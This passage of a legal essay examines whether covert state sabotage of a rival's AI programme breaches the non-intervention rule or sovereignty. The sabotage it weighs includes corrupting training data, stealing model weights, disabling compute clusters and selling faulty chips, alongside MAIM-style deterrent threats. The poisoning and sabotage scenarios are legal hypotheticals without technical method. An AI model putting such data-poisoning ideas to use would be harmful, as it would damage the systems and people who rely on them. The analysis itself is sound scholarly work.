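Two later statements also contain elements of the control account. In 2024 the Czech Republic defined coercion as activity intended to deprive a state, directly or indirectly, of its ability to control or govern its internal and external affairs. It added that one must consider whether the activity caused a change in the target's behaviour, which fits the restrictive account better. Costa Rica has one of the broadest positions. Its 2023 paper gives the prominent example of ransomware that cripples a state's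 public services, such as education or social security, or "simply" interferes with the state's ability to run them.

Almost all these examples concern elections or services the public depends on every day. The example closest to a research programme comes from the United States, which said in 2021 that a cyber operation that attempts to interfere coercively with a state's ability to protect its population's health, "for example, through vaccine research", could violate the rule.

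### The regional statements and the UN working group

The African Union's 2024 statement, made on behalf of 55 members, does not fully support either account. Its reference to restraining another state's will sounds restrictive, but it rejects the condition, found in the Dutch and Austrian definitions, that the coercing state must compel its target to act or refrain from acting involuntarily. The African Union also says that the definition needs further study.

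Later that year, the European Union and its member states published the *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (Council of the European Union, 2024). They wrote that coercion "could mean" compelling another state to pursue or forgo a course of action involuntarily. This is close to the Dutch definition, but "could" leaves room for others, and the member states expressly reserved their national positions. The Czech Republic can therefore keep its reference to control. The declaration also mentions coercive interference with cloud services and networks on another state's territory as possible intervention, but does not explain what would make the interference coercive.

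A United Nations working group open to all member states discussed the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025. It worked by consensus, so any government could block a definition it disliked. The group's final report, circulated in July 2025 as the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), settled that the non-intervention rule applies to cyber operations. States must not use them to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and an operation that falls short of force may still breach the rule. Governments had largely agreed on this already, and the sentence on non-intervention relies on a 2021 report by a smaller UN expert group.

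The report's section on international law does not define coercion or specify whether an attacker must make a demand, how serious the effects must be or how to treat failed attempts. Its list of topics on which states expressed views includes sovereignty, state responsibility, due diligence and humanitarian law, but not non-intervention. The list is not exhaustive, but the omission suggests that coercion was not central to the talks.

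This may be partly because governments disagreed about whether new law was needed at all. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter published by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two groups of states. Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan were among those that considered existing law sufficient and wanted to discuss how it applies. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba were among those that proposed new binding rules to fill what they saw as gaps. A few states, including Brazil, thought that discussing existing law could lead to new rules. A government that wants a new treaty has little reason to help refine the existing rule, and the final report left open the possibility of additional binding obligations.

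The working group passed the subject on to a permanent UN forum. According to *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, a brief from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, the forum was to hold a five-day plenary session each year, with international law as one of five subjects. States are to look for convergence on several principles, including non-intervention.

### Intent

Taken literally, the control account would cover a great deal, because states constantly limit what other states can achieve. Milanovic discusses three ways to narrow the account, one of which is to require that the coercing state intended to take control away.

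This requirement hardly matters under the demand test, because states make demands and threats deliberately, but it matters much more under the control account. Milanovic imagines that State A plants malware in State B's military command system and the malware spreads to the election commission, where it disrupts a vote. State A meant to attack the military but not to disrupt the election. In a variation, State A deliberately attacks State B's election, and the malware also disrupts an election in a third country.

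New Zealand requires intent, which it calls "a critical element of the rule", although it accepts that intent can be inferred from an operation's effects. The Czech Republic also requires intent, as did most of the Tallinn experts. Germany and the Netherlands require it as part of definitions based on the target's will or behaviour. Australia and the United Kingdom describe coercion by its effect on the target and do not expressly mention intent. Costa Rica treats intent as optional. In its view, a state coerces if it intends to coerce, uses coercive methods or eventually causes coercive effects.

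Without an intent requirement, even pollution could count as intervention. If smoke from State A forces State B to close schools and spend money protecting its people, State A has changed how State B runs its affairs. Milanovic finds it hard to call this coercion. In some cases, intervention might also become easier to prove than a breach of sovereignty, although lawyers regard intervention as the more serious wrong.

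Requiring intent may leave victims without a remedy. The third country in Milanovic's example has lost an election day whether or not State A meant to disrupt it, and State A could always claim that the damage was an accident. However, the third country may still be able to complain of a breach of sovereignty, which weakens the objection. Intent can also be proved. Courts look for it in a state's officials and agents, as they do when they decide whether a state has committed genocide. Milanovic favours requiring intent but concludes that present law does not settle the matter.

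Intent is different from motive. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice did not need to establish that the United States meant to overthrow the government, and Moynihan infers that the intervening state's motives matter little. A government that deliberately takes control of a decision away from another state has the necessary intent even if it believes it is preventing a disaster.

### Severity

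Milanovic also suggests that the loss of control must reach a certain severity. Hacking one voting machine is less serious than changing the totals in several key districts. An attack that cripples a country's vaccine distribution during a pandemic is worse than a minor intrusion into a hospital network, even if the hospital has to pay for repairs.

Several governments use such a threshold. New Zealand requires "significant effects", Ireland requires "sufficient seriousness", and the United Kingdom includes an operation's overall scale and effect among the relevant circumstances. Switzerland says that paralysing a company could amount to economic coercion if the company is "systemically relevant", which implies that attacks on less important firms would not. Costa Rica is again an exception, since it includes ransomware that merely interferes with public services.

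If severity did not matter, any deliberate intrusion that deprived a government of some control over a public service could be prohibited intervention. An attacker who kept a tax office offline for an hour would break the same rule as one who put the losing candidate in office after an election.

The objection is that nobody can say where the threshold lies. Funding rebels is coercive, but it is unclear whether funding a political party, a religious organisation or a newspaper is too, and whether it matters that the payments are secret. Disinformation may seriously damage a political system, but its effects are hard to measure. Export controls on computer chips raise the same difficulty. The African Union holds that the loss of choice need not be complete, which rules out one possible threshold but does not supply another.

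Milanovic replies that international law already uses tests of this sort. Lawyers identify force and armed attacks by their scale and effects, and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court defines the crime of aggression partly by "character, gravity and scale". Vagueness alone is therefore no reason to reject a legal test. But someone applying the law of force can compare a cyber operation with a bomb and count the dead or the broken machines, while there is no such familiar measure for loss of control. Germany and the Czech Republic try to supply one by asking whether a cyber operation is comparable in scale and effect to coercion or intervention by other means. Their test works for a hacked election, which resembles stuffing ballot boxes, but it helps little where lawyers disagree about what coercion by other means looks like.

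Milanovic admits that a severity test is less certain under the control account than under the demand test. Moynihan cites Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood, who suggest that pressure is not coercive if the target could reasonably resist it. This test works for threats but not for secret operations, because a state cannot decide whether to resist something it does not know about. It is more useful to ask how much of the affected function the state could still perform, how long it lost the rest, and how important the function was.

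### Failed attempts

Suppose State A plants malware to alter State B's election results, but State B's security service removes it before polling day. Read strictly, Milanovic's definition would not cover this attempt, because State A has not materially removed any of State B's control. He nevertheless thinks the rule should cover it. If State A paid army officers to overthrow State B's government and the police uncovered the plot, hardly anyone would deny that State A had intervened. He sees no reason to treat a failed cyber operation differently. The failure does affect the reparation State A owes, because State B has suffered less harm.

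The African Union says plainly that an unsuccessful attempt is unlawful, and Costa Rica agrees that coercion need not succeed. Moynihan takes the same view and compares a failed operation to a shot that misses its target, which is still a use of force. Other positions are harder to reconcile with this. New Zealand requires significant effects on a sovereign function, and an operation stopped in time has none. Romania requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target's affairs. Neither state expressly discusses failed attempts, so they may have had only successful operations in mind.

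Requiring success would penalise states with good defences here, as it would under the demand test. An attacker could also keep trying, and would break the rule only when an attempt succeeded.

Including failed attempts also has a drawback, because assessors must then establish intent. Spies enter foreign government networks to read files, and they may use some of the same means as saboteurs. If the victim expels an intruder before anything happens, only the intruder's purpose distinguishes an attempt to take control from ordinary espionage. Assessors would also have to judge severity by what the operation would probably have done. Costa Rica's position is therefore difficult to apply in full, because a lawyer who ignores intent cannot reliably recognise an attempt that had no effect.

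### Which account has more support

The CCDCOE collection, which runs to 2024, contains the positions of 27 states and the African Union. Eleven states describe coercion mainly in terms of changing the target's conduct, decisions or will: Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania and Switzerland. Australia, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe it mainly as loss of control. Canada and Costa Rica combine the two ideas, and the other ten, including the United States, China and France, give no general definition. The first, more restrictive wording therefore has more support, and the EU's cautious statement gives it some further support.

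Governments' own examples point towards the control account. Germany, Norway, Denmark, Israel and Poland all use the restrictive wording, yet they accept that tampering with an election can be intervention. They do not say that the attacker must demand anything. Poland even includes an operation that prevents people from filing their tax returns online. None of the eleven has rejected the control account, and a state that describes one form of coercion does not necessarily deny that there is another.

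Some scholars would prefer to drop the word "coercion" for covert cyber operations, because the word does not normally mean manipulating or disrupting a government. They would ask instead whether the operation prevented a state from freely exercising its functions. This test is close to the control account. France's 2019 statement comes close to it by describing unlawful interference as interference that causes or may cause harm to the country's political, economic, social or cultural system. But no government has openly proposed abandoning the coercion requirement, and most of those that have published positions treat it as essential.

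Most states have not defined coercion. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the new UN forum that over 100 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, individually or collectively. That leaves up to about 90 of the UN's 193 members that have published nothing. The African Union and the EU account for about 80 of the states with positions, and many of their members have never issued a national statement. A lawyer who applies the control account to a hacked election can cite governments that otherwise favour the restrictive wording. There is less support for applying it to attacks on hospitals, power and finance, and for most other government activities the lawyer has to argue from the general principle.

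## The two accounts applied to operations against an AI programme

Governments have said almost nothing about sabotage of AI research, so lawyers have to apply the two accounts of coercion to it themselves. Corn and Jensen have come closest to doing this. In a 2024 book chapter, which they summarised for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they asked whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by corrupting the data on which Chinese systems train. They conclude that international law does not rule out such operations, though they do not advocate them.

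### Corn and Jensen on corrupted data

Corn and Jensen note that international law has no rule specifically against cyber sabotage, just as it has none against espionage. An operation is unlawful only if it breaks a more general rule. They think corrupting data is unlikely to be a use of force, so the main legal obstacle is the non-intervention rule.

They then argue that whether the corruption is coercive depends on its intended outcome. The operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of "some protected prerogative". The act of corruption is not coercive in itself, and the type of data has little bearing on coercion, even if it matters for the reserved domain.

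This test combines the two accounts without choosing between them. Dictating a state's actions is coercion on the restrictive account, and depriving it of a prerogative is coercion on the control account. The test is easy to apply when a state makes a demand, but much harder when it only wants its rival to fall behind, because slowing a country down does not obviously dictate anything to it, and it is unclear which prerogative the country has lost.

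Corn and Jensen therefore conclude that some operations might be coercive, depending on factors such as the source of the data and their value to AI development. But "carefully crafted" operations below the level of force might not breach the rule of non-intervention, and in their view nothing else in international law would bar them. They add that lawyers must judge each case separately, with little state practice, if any, to guide them.

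"Carefully crafted" could mean that an operation does little harm, or that it harms only its target. The two have different legal effects. If State A keeps the harm small, it is less likely to cause a severe loss of control. If it confines the harm to the AI programme, it spares hospitals and banks that may share the same computers, but it also makes clear that State A meant to target State B's AI policy. Corn and Jensen treat intent as the decisive factor, so State A cannot make an operation lawful merely by targeting it precisely.

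### Verdicts on the four operations

The table applies both accounts to the four hypothetical operations. Milanovic keeps the demand test alongside his own, so an operation that passes the demand test is coercive in both columns.

| Operation | Restrictive account | Control account |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: State A copies the weights of State B's best model | Not coercive | Not coercive |
| Corruption: State A secretly spoils the training data | Not coercive | Possibly coercive, depending on how much control State B loses |
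| Disabling: State A shuts down a cluster and demands an end to the programme | Coercive, if the harm is serious enough | Coercive, for the same reason |
| Destruction: State A wrecks equipment and makes no demand | Coercive on the closed list, if the damage amounts to force; not coercive on the demand test | Coercive, if the damage is severe enough |

In the copying operation, State A makes no demand or threat. It could later threaten to publish the weights unless State B closed its programme, but that would be a separate act. State B does lose control over who uses its model, which is a real loss for a government that kept the model secret for defence reasons. But every state that is spied on loses control over who knows its secrets. If that were enough, ordinary spying would be intervention, and lawyers do not generally treat it that way. State B can still train, improve, release or withdraw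 its model, and its AI policy consists mainly of decisions like these.

The disabling operation is coercive because State A demands that State B end a programme it is free to continue, and threatens further outages if it refuses. State A sent the demand privately, but the demand only has to reach State B's government. It could even be unsigned. A kidnapper who hides his name can still extort a ransom, and State B's government would still know how to end the outages. The main doubt is that the outages may be too slight to put real pressure on State B if it has fifty such clusters and can move the work to another within a day.

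If State A had sent no message, the demand test would no longer apply, but the control account might. State A could end or prolong the outage whenever it liked, so it would decide each day whether State B could use its own cluster. This is closer to taking control than spoiling a batch of data is.

On the restrictive account, the destruction operation gives the same split result as Stuxnet. Wrecking a hall of equipment is force, which is on the closed list, but nobody has made a demand. On the control account, the severity of the loss depends partly on what State B can buy. It may lose a few weeks if it can replace the machines from stock, but could lose years if foreign suppliers refuse to sell it advanced chips. Whether the operation is coercive matters less here than in the other cases, because State A has already committed the more serious wrong of using force.

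The two accounts differ on the corruption operation because an assessor examines different things under each. Under the restrictive account, the assessor looks for pressure on State B's government and finds none, because officials think their engineers have made a mistake. Under the control account, the assessor looks at the programme and finds that State A has secretly influenced the outcome of a national project. State B's ignorance may increase the loss, because a government that does not know its data are corrupt has no reason to replace them. State B must still show that it lost control of something and did not merely suffer a setback.

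### Losing control or losing time

After the corruption operation, State B still decides whether to have an AI programme, how much to spend on it and whether to try again. State A has made the programme slower and more expensive. If that counts as a loss of control, the non-intervention rule covers almost any setback that one state deliberately causes another. But if delay never counts, State B would still be considered in control of its programme even if State A ruined every training run for ten years and the programme produced nothing.

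The argument for a narrow reading starts from elections. A state that changes another country's vote count makes a decision that belongs to that country's voters. Corrupting training data affects a model's quality, which State B could never simply decide, because training runs can disappoint even without sabotage. The saboteur therefore makes no decision that belongs to State B. International law leaves State B free to pursue advanced AI but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

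Governments do not confine themselves to decisions, however, when they give examples of coercion. Several of them mention hospitals, power stations and pipelines, where the government has already decided what it wants and the attacker stops it from happening. A government that may adopt any policy but cannot carry one out controls very little. It is also no answer that State B had no right to succeed. An athlete has no right to win a race, but a rival who drugs her has still wronged her. (The comparison shows only that sabotage is a wrong. Whether the wrong is coercion depends on how much control the victim has lost.)

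The best way to reconcile these examples is to ask whether the victim can make up the lost time. Patients in a hospital that loses electricity in an attack need treatment that day, so restoring the power next month does not help them. A research programme can usually repeat a failed experiment. The American example of interference with vaccine research lies between the two, because it concerns research, but people may die in a pandemic while they wait for the result. On this reasoning, State A takes control away from State B if it prevents State B from having a working AI system when State B's government has decided that it needs one, or if it continues the sabotage until the programme cannot finish. Causing a single failure that State B can repair does not take control away.

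State B may reply that it cannot make up the lost time, because the purpose of its programme was to be first. But State B can decide only whether to compete, since the result also depends on State A's programme. If being first were part of State B's reserved domain, State A would interfere with it just by building a better model sooner. An assessor should therefore measure the delay against what State B wanted its system to do, such as defend its networks or run its public services, rather than against its place in the race.

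The case is harder if the poor results persuade State B to close the programme. State B makes the decision itself, but on evidence State A faked. On the control account, State B has a good case if State A intended the closure, because the deception ended the programme just as an order from State A would have. If State A wanted only a few months' delay and State B overreacted, most definitions that require intent would not cover the closure.

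### Comparison with chip export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a difficult test of the control account. Like covert operations against an AI programme, they are meant to hold back a rival's technology, and they can do so without a demand. Milanovic accepts that they substantially affect China's ability to develop its own chip production, but he leaves open whether they are severe enough to count as intervention. Anyone who considers corrupting data coercive must either explain why refusing to sell chips is different or accept that both are coercive.

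The most obvious difference between export controls and covert data corruption is secrecy. China knows about the export controls, so it can look for other suppliers, invest in its own factories, or negotiate. A victim of corrupted data can do none of these things until it finds the cause. But on the control account, coercion does not depend on what the victim knows. A prisoner in handcuffs has lost control of his hands even though he knows it. If an open loss of control can be coercive, export controls are not exempt from the rule just because they are public. Secrecy would not obviously make a refusal to sell worse, either. If State A secretly told its manufacturers to turn down State B's orders, State B would have a grievance, but few lawyers would call the refusal intervention merely because State A had hidden it.

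Severity does not help to distinguish sabotage from export controls, because the controls often have the larger effect. An export ban can affect every laboratory in a country for years, while one batch of corrupted data may spoil a single model. If severity alone determined coercion, export controls would often be more coercive than sabotage. Most people who want to prohibit sabotage would be reluctant to accept this, and so would the governments that impose the controls.

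Intrusion better distinguishes refusing to sell chips from corrupting training data. When State A refuses to sell chips, it withholds something of its own. State B is free to build an AI industry, but it has no right to State A's products unless a trade agreement gives it one. When State A corrupts State B's training data, it intrudes into State B's systems and damages something State B already has. The *Nicaragua* judgment fits this distinction, though the Court did not explain its reasoning in these terms. The American measures that the Court declined to treat as intervention, including the trade embargo, withheld trade or aid, while the United States carried out those it condemned on Nicaragua's territory, directly or through the contras.

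Interference with State B's own resources or institutions is what matters, whether or not State A breaks into a network. Suppose State A sells State B chips with a hidden fault that makes its models perform badly. No agency has entered State B's systems, because State B bought and installed the chips itself. Yet this is more like corrupting data than imposing an export ban. State B planned its programme around machines that it owned and believed to be sound, whereas a state facing a ban knows what it lacks. The two methods of sabotage also serve the same strategic purpose. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* lists both contaminated training data and a compromised supply of AI chips as ways to reduce a rival's national power in AI.

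This distinction identifies whose control State A has taken, and severity determines whether that is enough. Both conditions are necessary. The copying operation involves intrusion but takes too little control from State B, while an export ban may do great damage but takes nothing State B already had. The distinction does not depend on intrusion being unlawful by itself, which Britain disputes.

The distinction is less clear when other countries are involved. If State A threatens to punish companies in State C for selling chips to State B, it is doing more than withholding its own goods. State C could complain that State A is dictating its trade policy, much as the countries that the United States pressured over Huawei could. State B's position is weaker, since it has no general right to buy from State C either. Export controls can also become coercive under the demand test. If State A offers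 to lift them once State B ends its AI programme, it has made a demand about State B's policy, and whether the controls are coercive then depends on whether the harm is serious enough.

### A delay of 90 days and a delay of a year

A hypothetical example shows how an assessor might judge severity. State B is about as advanced as the leading AI companies and plans a 90-day training run. State A corrupts the data, the resulting model performs poorly, and State B repeats the run once with clean data. It has lost 90 days, not counting the time its engineers spent looking for the fault. In a second version, State A corrupts so much data over so long a period that the whole programme falls a year behind.

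These delays can be compared with the lag between open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. The average gap on Epoch AI's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

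The four-month gap is about 120 days. A 90-day delay would use up three-quarters of it, leaving State B with a model somewhat better than anything it could download. A one-year delay, about three times the gap, would put State B about eight months behind the open models, and its own programme would temporarily be worth less than a model it could download for free. A delay that puts State B behind the open models is a reasonable place to start looking for a severe loss of control.

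The estimate of four months is uncertain. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports that the gap on the same index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The 90-day delay would equal a three-month gap and fall short of any longer one. The year-long delay would exceed even an eight-month gap by half.

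No government has proposed this measure, and it has a weakness that State A would exploit. If State B can download an open model that is only four months behind, it never loses much more than four months of capability, however badly its own programme fails. Whether the open model makes good the loss depends on why State B had a programme. The point is fair if State B merely wanted a useful tool. But if its policy was to avoid depending on foreign developers, the download is no substitute, because those developers decide what to release and when. State B could also hardly use an open model for a secret military purpose with the same confidence as one it had trained itself.

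Other facts could outweigh the number of days. A 90-day delay to the only model that State B intends to use for air defence is more serious than the same delay to one of ten research models. Repetition also matters, because four operations that each delay State B by 90 days add up to almost a year. If the same agency planned all four, an assessor should add the delays together so that State A does not escape the rule by dividing one campaign into small parts.

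On the control account, having to repeat one training run is probably too small a loss to be coercive, while a year's delay to the whole programme could be severe enough. The year's delay is therefore more likely to meet New Zealand's requirement of significant effects. Costa Rica, which sets a low threshold, might find coercion in both cases. On the restrictive account, neither operation is coercive, because neither comes with a demand, whether the delay lasts 90 days or a year.

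### "Stop, or we will sabotage you"

MAIM works by deterrence, so rivals must expect sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to sabotage to be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. They also say the threat gives a state "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", such as inspections.

Suppose State A tells State B's government to stop its AI programme or have its data sabotaged. On the restrictive account, this threat is coercive if the threatened harm is serious enough, because State A is attaching harm to the refusal of a demand about a matter that State B may decide freely. If State A instead carries out the same sabotage without communicating any demand or threat, the restrictive account finds no coercion. The control account covers some of these secret operations, but mild sabotage still falls below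 the severity threshold.

A demand for inspections is less burdensome for State B than a demand to stop, but it still concerns a matter that State B may decide freely. Even if State B has a duty to assess the dangers of its models, it can normally choose who carries out the assessment. It has no obligation to admit a rival's inspectors unless it has agreed to do so.

Not every form of MAIM involves a threat in this sense, which requires State A to convey, by words or conduct, that it will act if State B continues. Hendrycks and colleagues also present MAIM as an existing situation in which states know that their rivals could sabotage them. The ability to sabotage is not itself a threat, just as a country does not threaten its neighbours merely by having a navy.

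Sabotage can itself convey a demand. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could answer a determined rival with escalating interventions that "communicate rising discomfort", and that an early escalation can signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. Such an operation is no longer silent sabotage, and if State B can work out from it what State A wants, the demand test applies even though State A never stated the demand.

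Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter even if no one can attribute it. This creates a legal middle case between an open threat and a secret operation. Once State A has announced that it will sabotage a certain kind of project, State B may reasonably connect an unexplained failure with the announcement. If State A did corrupt the data, it has carried out its threat and kept up the pressure, even if State B never proves it. State A has still coerced State B by making the threat if the failure was an ordinary fault.

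It is less clear how specific the threat must be. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about where the lines are, and they are right that a vague threat can influence behaviour. But a threat is coercive only if State B knows roughly what to avoid. A warning against "fully automated AI research" is probably specific enough, but a warning against "destabilising" projects may not be, unless the two governments have clarified the term in talks.

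The means that State A threatens to use also matter. MAIM's escalation ladder includes physical attacks on data centres. Threatening such an attack is a threat of force, which is coercive on every account and separately prohibited by the UN Charter. A threat to degrade training runs is coercive only if the harm would be unlawful or severe enough, depending on which threshold one accepts. For a state that follows MAIM, the threats most likely to deter a rival are therefore also the easiest to condemn.

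### Whether a deterrent threat only defends

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) called MAIM's threats coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threats are self-defence and only preserve the balance of power.

State A can be coercing State B even if, as in one version of this reply, it does not want to change anything and asks only that State B not take a further step. Strategists distinguish deterring an action from compelling one, but the legal definitions of coercion cover both. The Dutch and Swiss definitions expressly include making a state refrain from something it would otherwise do. A threat that stops State B from starting a programme is therefore as coercive as one that makes it close a programme down.

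The argument that states routinely make defensive threats without objection is stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja mention American generals who have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Whatever one thinks of the weapon, that threat is meant to prevent something other states have no right to do, so it does not intrude on their reserved domain. MAIM's threats are meant to prevent State B from developing a technology, which it is normally free to do. The non-intervention rule therefore permits the American demand but forbids MAIM's, even if State A is equally frightened in both cases.

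If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a bid for AI dominance is itself coercive, State A would be resisting a wrong rather than committing one. But training a powerful model does not meet either account of coercion, because State B has made no demand and State A still controls its own affairs, even if it fears losing that control later. Corn and Jensen similarly conclude that China's AI development is in most cases not prohibited intervention against the United States. If State B announced that other governments must obey it once its system was ready, State A could lawfully press it to withdraw the threat. A demand to abandon the whole programme would be harder to justify, because State B could withdraw the threat and keep the programme.

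State A's conduct can be coercive even if its purpose is defensive, because neither account makes an exception for a state that acts out of fear. The defensive purpose matters more when State A seeks an excuse for its conduct.

The two governments could avoid the problem by agreement. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to "threats of preventative war", and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that MAIM could include joint off-switches. If State B freely agreed that State A could disable a project that broke agreed limits, State A would not be coercing State B by disabling one within those terms. However, a treaty that State B signed under an unlawful threat of air strikes on its data centres would be void. If State A had threatened only to corrupt State B's training data, the treaty would not be void under the same rule,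 because the law of treaties protects a state from threats of force but not from every kind of coercion.

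## Whether the operation is unlawful without coercion

Covert sabotage that coerces nobody may still be unlawful, because it can breach rules other than non-intervention. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo was not prohibited intervention but did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The Court also found that American aircraft had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying over the country without permission, and this finding did not depend on whether the flights coerced Nicaragua.

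State A should therefore check its treaties with State B, some of which may protect State B's companies and their property. But few rivals have a treaty that deals with cyber sabotage, so the main question is usually whether the operation breaches State B's sovereignty.

### The rule in the Tallinn Manual 2.0

Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) describes two ways a cyber operation can violate sovereignty.

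One way an operation can be unlawful without coercion is by causing a serious enough effect on the other state's territory. Physical damage or injury qualifies unless it is trivial. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view is that a permanent loss of functionality also qualifies, as does having to repair or replace components. He cites the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives. The Manual's experts could not agree on whether milder effects, such as altered data or a temporary outage, qualify.

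The other way is to interfere with an inherently governmental function, or to usurp it by performing it in the other state's place. These are functions that only states may perform or authorise others to perform, such as collecting taxes, holding elections and enforcing the law. The victim state does not have to show damage on this basis.

Inherently governmental functions are a narrower category than the reserved domain. A state may decide freely how to organise its universities, but in many countries private bodies run them, so teaching students is not inherently governmental. Schmitt makes an exception for universities working on a pandemic response at the government's request, because dealing with a pandemic is a governmental function. Similarly, most of the work of AI laboratories is not governmental, but some of it may be.

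### Whether sovereignty is a rule or only a principle

Everyone accepts that sovereignty is a principle of international law. The dispute is over whether a cyber operation can breach it without breaching a more specific rule. In a 2018 speech reproduced in the CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2018)*, Jeremy Wright, then British attorney general, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental but said he could not derive from it any prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. Britain repeated this view in 2021 and 2022, and added in 2021 that any prohibition must be clearly established in customary law or a treaty.

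Gary Corn and Robert Taylor had made the scholarly case for this view in 2017. They argued that sovereignty is a background principle to which states have given different content in different settings. For example, a foreign ship may pass peacefully through another state's coastal waters, but a foreign aircraft may not enter its airspace without permission. If states had to work out separate rules for the sea and the air, lawyers cannot simply deduce a rule for computer networks from the general principle.

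Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, defend the rule and point out that the experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual accepted it unanimously. They also cite the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters. On this view, the special regimes for ships and aircraft do not disprove the general rule, because ships would have no right to be in another state's waters without a right of passage.

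Britain presumes that a remote operation is lawful unless states have agreed to forbid it, while defenders of the rule presume that interference on foreign territory is unlawful unless states have agreed to permit it. Neither presumption is self-evident, so governments' stated positions matter a great deal, and most governments that have taken a clear position affirm the rule.

Gronke and Steinbrecher name twelve such governments in their study of the UN working group, including France, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore. Norway's statement in the CCDCOE collection describes sovereignty as both a principle and "a primary rule in its own right", and Finland and the Czech Republic agree. When NATO adopted a doctrine for cyber operations in 2020 that treated sovereignty as a rule, Britain entered a reservation. Schmitt found that year that no other state had publicly taken Britain's position.

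The United States has not fully joined either side. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, expressed some sympathy with the British view. A year later the American government said that a remote operation on another state's territory is not unlawful in itself, but that some operations could be unlawful even if they were neither force nor intervention. It did not specify which. New Zealand accepts the rule but limits it. In 2025 it denied that sovereignty prohibits every unauthorised intrusion or every effect on foreign territory, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

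The UN working group avoided the question of whether an operation is unlawful without coercion. Its members agreed in 2025 that conduct below the threshold of force may still be contrary to "State sovereignty", but they listed sovereignty among the principles of international law. Britain can accept that wording because it regards sovereignty as a general principle rather than a separate rule.

Governments returned to the subject in July 2026, at the first plenary session of the group's permanent successor. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), records that Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, put sovereignty and intervention first among five areas of law that need more discussion. Costa Rica repeated the Tallinn categories of physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with governmental functions. Britain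 listed its published statements on intervention, countermeasures, force and armed conflict, but did not mention sovereignty. China submitted a paper on what it calls digital sovereignty. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China upholds every country's right to choose its own path of AI development. His statement is evidence that China regards AI policy as part of its reserved domain, but it does not specify which cyber operations breach China's sovereignty.

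### What depends on the dispute

If the sovereignty rule exists, an operation that is not coercive may still violate it, though this is a less serious charge than unlawful intervention. Without that rule, the operation may be lawful, because few other general rules apply below the threshold of force. A lawyer who rejects the sovereignty rule but thinks secret sabotage should be unlawful therefore has a strong reason to argue for a lower threshold for coercion.

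The British government has done roughly this. According to Computer Weekly's *Applying international law to cyber will be a tall order*, Suella Braverman presented the non-intervention rule in a 2022 speech as a clearly established basis for judging what states do. She gave her broad definition of coercion in the same speech. By contrast, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany, which define coercion most narrowly, all accept the sovereignty rule. They have less need for a broad definition, because under that rule an operation that is not coercive may still be unlawful. The Czech Republic and Costa Rica are exceptions, since they accept the sovereignty rule and also define coercion broadly.

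Lowering the threshold for coercion makes it harder to exclude export controls on computer chips from the ban on intervention. The sovereignty rule does not normally raise this problem.

A state that rejects a separate rule against violating sovereignty also cannot rely on that rule when it is the victim. If a foreign agency secretly spoiled a training run at a British laboratory, Britain, which rejects the rule, would have to prove intervention or force. Without that proof, it would have no legal basis for countermeasures and could respond only with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats.

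### Applying the rule to sabotage

The destruction operation clearly violates State B's sovereignty, because State A physically damages equipment on State B's territory. Who owns the equipment doesn't matter. Schmitt counts effects on private infrastructure as well as government systems, and Germany says that an attack on a company of no special public importance can violate sovereignty. The sovereignty rule therefore protects a private laboratory even if its work has no connection with government policy, whereas the non-intervention rule would require such a connection.

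The disabling operation stops the cluster from working but does not break it. State A can end the outage at will, and State B does not have to replace anything. On the prevailing view that Schmitt describes, this may not be enough to make the operation unlawful. The Czech Republic's wider test, which the CCDCOE reproduces, includes disruption of infrastructure that significantly affects national security, the economy, public health or the environment. The loss of a national AI cluster could well do so. Costa Rica gives ransomware, which also makes systems unusable without breaking them, as an example of lost functionality. State B therefore has a good case under several national positions, even if the outages are too mild to be coercive.

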